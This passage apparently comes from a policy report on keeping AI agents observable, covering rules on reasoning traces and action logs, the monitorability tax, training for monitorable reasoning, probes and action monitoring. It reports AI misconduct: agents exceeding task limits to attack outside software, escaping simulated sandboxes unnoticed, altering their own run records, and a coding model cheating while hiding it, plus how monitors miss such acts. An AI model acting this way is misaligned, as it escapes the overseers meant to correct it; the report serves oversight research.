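The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, is a more promising way to give outsiders access to reasoning traces. As part of monitoring after release, it asks signatories to give independent evaluators access to the chains of thought of their most capable released models, where available. The European Commission can also demand information from the developers of such models and evaluate the models itself.

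California and New York regulate developers instead of individual systems. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its version of the safety framework and covers loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but most categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it would probably have counted only if it showed a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Incident reports are also exempt from California's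 public records law, so a victim couldn't use that law to get one.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Neither state requires developers to keep reasoning traces or action logs, though a company could hardly investigate an incident properly without them.

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The terms remain largely secret, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Government testers can presumably record what a model does in their own tests,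 but the public can't tell whether they also get raw reasoning traces.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Reasoning traces | Action logs | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Not mentioned | At least six months; authorities can demand them | Registration for many systems, but not for each running agent |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in use | Access for independent evaluators | No general duty | None |
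| California SB 53 | In force | None | None; incident reports only | None |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | None | None; incident reports only | None |
| US voluntary framework | In use, terms not public | Unknown | No known duty for agents in use | None known |

The last column is almost empty. The AI Act requires systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, but that disclosure doesn't identify whose agents they are.

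*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) traces part of the problem to how these regimes decide whom to regulate. Their thresholds are based on the computation used to train a model and exclude computation during use. An agent can therefore gain a great deal of ability from longer reasoning, better tools and repeated attempts without crossing any threshold. The criticism is fair for the thresholds, but the AI Act's logging articles apply to systems in use, whatever their size.

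Courts may open more records to outsiders than any of these laws do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. In an American civil suit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, which could include raw traces and logs that no statute mentions. But the process is slow, a judge may keep the documents confidential, and it covers only records the company hasn't already deleted.

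### Privacy, concentration and the cost to small companies

All of these records contain information about people. The log of Ruth's trip shows where she will sleep on two nights. The trace might be more intrusive, because an agent choosing a hotel could write down guesses about things she never told it, such as her health, her religion or who was travelling with her. Ansari points out that monitoring each request to a model affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run does, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology.

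Record-keeping can also concentrate power. If a few developers had to retain every trace, they would hold a detailed account of how thousands of other businesses work, and a single break-in could expose it. Some researchers have proposed that cloud companies keep records for regulators, which would leave even fewer companies holding them. Chan and colleagues already expect companies that provide access to agents to hold substantial power. For reasons like these, they did not call for their measures to be adopted at once.

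Small companies have a different complaint, about the cost of handling the records. Storage is cheap. If Ruth's software company handled 10,000 bookings a day and kept one megabyte for each, six months of logs would come to about 1,800 gigabytes, or $36 a month at two cents a gigabyte. Coding agents produce far more than that, but for most small deployers the larger costs would be keeping the data secure, removing personal details and answering requests from investigators. A firm of six people has no legal department to do this work, as a large company does.

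To avoid a central archive, Ruth's employer, the software company, the model's developer, the airline and the hotel could each keep their own part of the record. An investigator would then have to collect all five parts. If each company has a 90% chance of still having its part, and the chances are independent, the investigator will get the complete set only 59% of the time. Splitting the archive also wouldn't reduce the small company's costs, and a dishonest company could lose its part on purpose. Ansari found that 15 of 20 proposed mechanisms for governing models in use already have the necessary technology in commercial production, but that this readiness depends on the deployer cooperating.

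Deleting records after a fixed period protects people like Ruth from having their travel history kept forever. This works for harms that are discovered quickly, such as a fraudulent payment, but the records of slower harms may be gone before anyone looks for them. It would be better to vary the period by type of action, with a few weeks for searches and several years for hiring decisions, although somebody would have to classify the actions correctly.

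Another option is to keep the records sealed until something goes wrong. An investigator could then open the log of one booking without reading everyone else's. This is probably the best balance for raw traces, since it addresses much of the concern about distillation and privacy. But it limits only who reads the records. Companies would still have to collect data on every user, because nobody knows in advance which booking will matter.

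Somebody also has to notice the incident before anyone can unseal the record. The police in Philadelphia would never have asked to see a trace, and Anthropic discovered Claude's false tip only because it read its own records. A rule that allowed access only after an incident would have prevented that discovery if it had also applied to the developer.

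## Ways to keep agents observable, and what they cost

Engineering choices made before an investigator asks for an agent's records determine most of what those records can show. Six of these choices matter most, based on the evidence so far.

| Choice | Record affected | Effect on visibility | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading traces | Reasoning trace | A penalty for revealing remarks can teach an agent to omit them and keep misbehaving | Strong for heavy, deliberate grading; weak for small accidental amounts |
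| Reasoning without text | Reasoning trace | Monitors have less to read, or nothing | Strong for the shorter traces of recent models; only small models tested for fully latent reasoning |
| Summarising traces | Reasoning trace, as customers receive it | A summary can leave out the reason for an action | Moderate; developers document the practice, but measurements of the lost detection are scarce |
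| Shared credentials | Action log and identifier | Outsiders can't tell an agent from its user, or one agent from another | Strong; shared logins blurred Hugging Face's logs |
| Unlogged sub-agents | Action log | Investigators can't connect an action to the request behind it | Moderate; it follows from how logs work, but documented cases are few |
| Plain-language messages between agents | Messages in the log | People and monitors can read what agents tell each other | Moderate; METR relied on such messages in one large investigation, though agents can write false ones |

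Separate credentials, parent links for sub-agents and messages in plain language require little sacrifice. Ruth's software company could adopt all three without changing which flights its agent finds.

Requiring agents to use plain language may sacrifice more efficiency in the future. Taylor and colleagues point out that today's systems also store their memories as text, and that future ones might store them as lists of numbers or keep updating their weights between sessions. Agents that exchanged activations could communicate far more in one step than a word can, so a developer that required text would give up some efficiency, a trade-off that already exists for reasoning traces.

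### The monitorability tax

OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold. It gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. Among models with equal scores, a smaller model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly.

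OpenAI gave no single figure for the resulting tax, but an example with invented prices shows what it includes. Suppose a large model costs £10 per million tokens and a small one £2. The large model uses one million tokens to handle a day's bookings and the small one uses eight million, so switching to the small model raises the bill from £10 to £16. The software company could have spent that £16 on 1.6 million tokens from the large model and got slightly better results. The tax is therefore the extra £6 plus that small loss of ability, and OpenAI uses the term for both. OpenAI didn't count the longer wait, which might matter more to Ruth than the £6.

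The software company buys the tokens, so it would pay first, though it would probably pass the cost on to employers like Ruth's. A developer that sells subscriptions at a flat price would have to absorb the cost or raise the price. Инк notes that longer reasoning could increase costs and delays for companies that handle millions of requests. The airline would benefit from an agent that was easier to investigate but would pay nothing for it. The software company therefore has less reason to pay for monitorability than it would if it bore the cost of every fraud.

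The finding is limited because OpenAI trained each model only once, and its medium-sized model didn't fit the trend well. The finding also applies only when the large model would run at low effort. If a job needs the largest model at full effort, no smaller model can do it, so switching to one isn't a way to make the agent easier to monitor.

### Training models to be monitorable

Training might reduce the tax by making short traces more informative. In October 2026, two groups of researchers reported methods for doing this.

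Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows it. The model answers the same prompt several times. For each output, the training software calculates how likely the model was to produce it after its own trace, and compares that with the average likelihood after all the traces:

reward = log(probability after its own trace / average probability after all the traces)

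The software also divides the reward by the length of the output. Suppose Ruth's agent tries her booking four times and splits the fare in one attempt. The probability of splitting the fare is 0.8 after the trace from that attempt and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the trace had contained nothing that made splitting the fare more likely, the two probabilities would have been equal and the reward zero.

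The method focuses on the least informative traces. It also penalises changes in what the model does after a given trace, which discourages the model from giving old words a new private meaning. Training doesn't use a monitor, so the model gets no feedback about how to fool one.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small coding model they had trained to cheat and hide its cheating. The table shows their average rates as approximate numbers per 1,000 attempts.

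| | Before | Reward only | Reward plus penalty for changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 112 | 207 | 486 |
| Attempts that cheated | 863 | 107 | 266 |
| Cheating the monitor missed | 851 | 49 | 167 |
| False alarms | 4 | 179 | 29 |

The monitor missed many fewer cases of cheating under the full method (last column), mainly because the model cheated less. It still caught only 37% of the cheating that did occur. The version without the penalty let less cheating through but produced six times as many false alarms and fewer than half as many correct programs.

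The researchers also trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to write shorter traces, which made it harder to monitor, then used their method to reverse the loss. On one set of science questions, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24%. The method also improved monitorability in models whose traces had not been degraded, but it made their traces about twice as long on a test of ethical judgment, so the customer would still pay more.

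*Learning to Be Monitored*, by a group at Yale, tested three methods on two small Qwen models and Mistral Small 3.2. Two of the methods give a copy of the model extra guidance on explaining its decisions, and train the original to imitate the copy. The third uses reinforcement learning and includes a monitor in the training. Each training task contains a planted influence, such as a hint or an incentive to deceive. The model gets 4 points if its answer follows the influence and its trace gives the influence as the reason, loses 2 if only one of these is true, and gets 0 if neither is.

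*Learning to Be Monitored* reports that monitorability rose on average in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor, and in 26 of 27 on a stricter measure. Gains ranged from almost nothing to 30.5 points out of 100. The largest was for the Mistral model, whose score rose from 45.8 to 76.3 after reinforcement learning.

Both groups put pressure on the trace, which is worrying because developers have been trying to avoid that. In March, OpenAI described a continuing commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the chain of thought. Rewarding disclosure is safer than penalising it, because the model gains nothing by staying silent. But a model can also learn to disclose things that aren't true. The Yale reward gives a model 4 points for crediting the hint even if it would have given the same answer without it. On tasks with an incentive to deceive, an openly deceptive answer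 gets 4 points and an honest one gets none.

One of the Yale examples shows how hard it is to tell what the training achieved. Researchers asked a model to advertise a privacy app that secretly collected data, and added that downloads would suffer if it didn't stress privacy. Before training, the model wrote that it must refuse to deceive people for the sake of downloads, then promoted the app's privacy anyway. After training, it gave downloads as the reason in its traces, and the monitors accepted this every time. That may have been the true reason, or the kind of reason that earned points in training. The researchers say their scores don't establish that traces became more faithful, and they didn't test models that were trying to hide something.

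Anwar and colleagues' method avoids rewarding any particular confession, but it can still reward a trace such as "pay £231, then £31", which predicts the output very well without giving the reason for it. The gains also come from small experiments, several on deliberately damaged models. Developers would be unwise to use either approach on a model whose traces are already informative until someone shows that the gains survive further training and attempts at evasion. Repairing a model with poor traces is less risky because there is less to lose.

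### Activation probes and interpretability

If traces keep getting less informative, overseers could examine a model's activations directly. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and raises a flag if the total passes a threshold. Developers choose the weights using examples they have labelled, for instance as safe or unsafe.

Anwar and colleagues compared how well a probe and two monitors that read text could predict, from part of a trace, whether a small DeepSeek model would go on to give an unsafe answer. Each figure is the average of the share of safe cases and the share of unsafe cases predicted correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

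| Test | Weaker text monitor | Stronger text monitor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% | 63.8% | 71.4% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% | 68.1% | 74.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

The probe outperformed both text monitors every time, though even the stronger text monitor was far from the best available in late 2026. All three improved after the monitorability training, and the probe kept its lead. Training that improves traces may therefore also improve probes.

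Developers have started to deploy simple probes in some products, according to Taylor and colleagues. When OpenAI launched Astra in September, *Astra is hard to monitor* criticized the company for using no such techniques and for having no promising backup. The first criticism is now out of date, because OpenAI's new monitoring system was checking activations by late October.

Training a probe requires labelled examples of what it should detect, whereas a readable trace can reveal a motive that no one thought to look for. A developer could train a probe to recognise reasoning about deception in general, but it would be harder to train one to recognise an intention to avoid Ruth's £250 rule, which nobody outside her company has heard of.

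Interpretability research aims to fill that gap by working out what a model's activations represent. Taylor and colleagues report that developers use the more advanced techniques experimentally in audits, but that the techniques are not mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them. Li and colleagues tried seven methods, and none could locate the influence of an expert's opinion, even on a small model.

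Outsiders can use these tools on any model whose weights are public. For other models, an ordinary customer account returns text but no activations. The developer could run a probe for a regulator and report the score, but the regulator would have to supervise the test or trust the result. Developers don't need to store huge files of activations, because running a saved transcript through the same model recreates them. An investigator would need both the raw transcript and a working copy of the model, and METR had no such copy of the research model from the Hugging Face attack.

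### Stronger monitoring of actions

Action monitoring is the one substitute that doesn't require access to the model, so outsiders can use it on whatever logs they have. It also works when there is no reasoning trace to read. In some of the successful simulated attacks that OpenAI ran at Astra's highest reasoning settings, the model called tools without writing any reasoning, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

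Conventional security tools can catch quite sophisticated behaviour. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model facing an impossible task ran code on an outside service and used it to try to reach the institute's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert, Help Net Security reports.

The evidence from December is less encouraging. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with 32% for an unnamed newer model and less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions, but escapes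 that need only a few ordinary-looking steps are much harder to catch.

Taylor and colleagues therefore describe action monitoring as a floor for oversight. It works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating, such as copying a password file, but not when the harm depends on motive or on a pattern, as in Ruth's booking. Giving the monitor more time to reason may not overcome this limitation. In OpenAI's tests, monitors given more time improved faster if they could read the agent's chain of thought than if they saw only its actions.

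In one AISI test, however, a monitor missed more violations when it was also given the agent's reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations with the action log alone and 51% with the full reasoning added, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records. A plausible explanation is that the monitor accepted the agent's justifications. AISI also warned that models from the same family may have the same blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full reasoning traces only with OpenAI's models. A sensible precaution would be to have one monitor judge the actions before another reads the trace, and to investigate if either flags a violation.

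Overseers could also ask the agent directly. Some experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed think that training models to be forthcoming could become a central part of oversight, though others doubt that honesty learned in training would carry over to real use. The method is currently weak. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models identified it and called it wrong less than half the time.

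AISI concluded in December that other methods can't yet fully replace readable reasoning. Each covers only part of what a good trace offers. Traces can even provide evidence of tampering with logs. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own run records, but that their reasoning stayed transparent in those cases.

### Commit to readable reasoning, or plan for its loss

Supporters of preserving readable reasoning see its readability as a lucky accident that developers could easily give up. Korbak and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, calls this recommendation a gentle way of saying that giving up readable reasoning would be highly dangerous.

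The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes industry norms based on this idea. The Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers, wants companies to publish monitorability scores and use them when choosing algorithms, data and architectures. It also asks them not to train reasoning traces to "look nice" and, until interpretability methods offer similar insight, to prefer architectures that need written text for long reasoning. A developer might, for example, reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

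The Forum's advice on training and architecture applies only "all else equal", so other considerations can override any of it. For example, rewarding each correct step of reasoning might make a model safer even if it damaged the trace. That flexibility is reasonable, but it means a company can always cite some other consideration to set the advice aside.

Governments could go further and require a minimum monitorability score before release. This would need a standard test, which doesn't exist yet, and the rule would not cover models that developers only use themselves. According to Инк, AISI warned the British prime minister on 30 November that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. The institute plans to publish draft voluntary standards for monitoring frontier models, and these could cover internal use.

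A limit on architecture would be easier to define. A regulator could cap the number of dependent steps a model may take before it writes a token. Such a cap would rule out models that do nearly all their reasoning in activations, but one set at twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed Astra. Much of Astra's loss of monitorability seems to have come from general ability, which a cap on depth doesn't limit.

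People who expect readable reasoning to fade think such measures can only delay its loss. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that monitoring the chain of thought will probably never be easier than it is now, and that within a year it will very likely be inadequate for what developers now use it to do. Pachocki and colleagues also expect it to get harder as models become more intelligent. On this view, money spent preserving traces would be better spent on making agents behave well, containing them when they don't, and developing other ways to detect misbehaviour.

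Some evidence supports putting resources into improving agents' behaviour. In an AISI simulation, Astra completed an unauthorised attack on outside software projects in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Financial Express reports. Astra often acknowledged the limits of its task in its reasoning and then exceeded them, so a readable trace would have helped someone detect the attacks. The attacks became much rarer when researchers gave Astra a clearer instruction that anything not listed was out of bounds.

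Containment slows development, however, which makes the monitorability tax look less unusual. OpenAI says a significant number of its projects remained paused while it moved them to more secure systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and that containing agents may now require substantial computing resources and slower training.

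The two sides disagree mainly about how long reasoning will stay readable, and their plans conflict only when they compete for the same money. Developers give up little by keeping graders from seeing traces, and doing so is worthwhile even if traces stay useful for only another year or two. Giving up a much more capable architecture is a far larger sacrifice, and it is harder to justify if better pretraining will make traces less useful anyway.

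### When rivals gain from less readable designs

A developer that wants to make this sacrifice also has to worry about its competitors. Suppose two developers share a market worth 10. If both use the same kind of design, each earns 5. If only one switches to a cheaper, less readable design, it earns 7 and its rival earns 3. Each switch also raises the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, at an expected cost of 1.5 to each developer. The table shows one developer's earnings after subtracting these expected costs.

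| | Rival stays readable | Rival switches |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stays readable | 5 | 1.5 |
| Developer switches | 5.5 | 2 |

The developer gains 0.5 by switching, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both switch, even if both are careful about safety, and each ends up with 2 instead of 5.

With these figures, a penalty of more than 0.5 for switching would keep both designs readable. So would a smaller commercial advantage for the less readable design. If that design earned only 6 and left the rival 4, each developer would do better by staying readable whatever the other did. Training that reduced the commercial disadvantage of readable reasoning could therefore help as much as regulation, and wouldn't require an agreement.

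Galetti suspects commercial pressure goes beyond running costs. A company preparing to sell shares might prefer not to see its models' reasoning, because it can't disclose what it doesn't know. Galetti admits this is speculation, and OpenAI's frank reporting of Astra's decline counts against it. But investors could punish a company for disclosing bad news that stayed hidden at rivals with less readable models.

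An agreement would also need a measure that companies can compare. Thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has suggested pacing AI development by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing out their reasoning, so a limit on how low perplexity can go might slow the loss of readable reasoning as a side effect. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's study found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling their traces.

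National rules would cover only some of the competitors. An American limit on architecture could give Chinese developers the advantage shown in the table, and a Chinese limit could give it to American developers. Galetti wants the two governments to work together, and their officials met in September to discuss a channel for raising concerns about AI. A treaty on readable reasoning would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would need to see a rival country's most valuable designs, including those of unreleased models.
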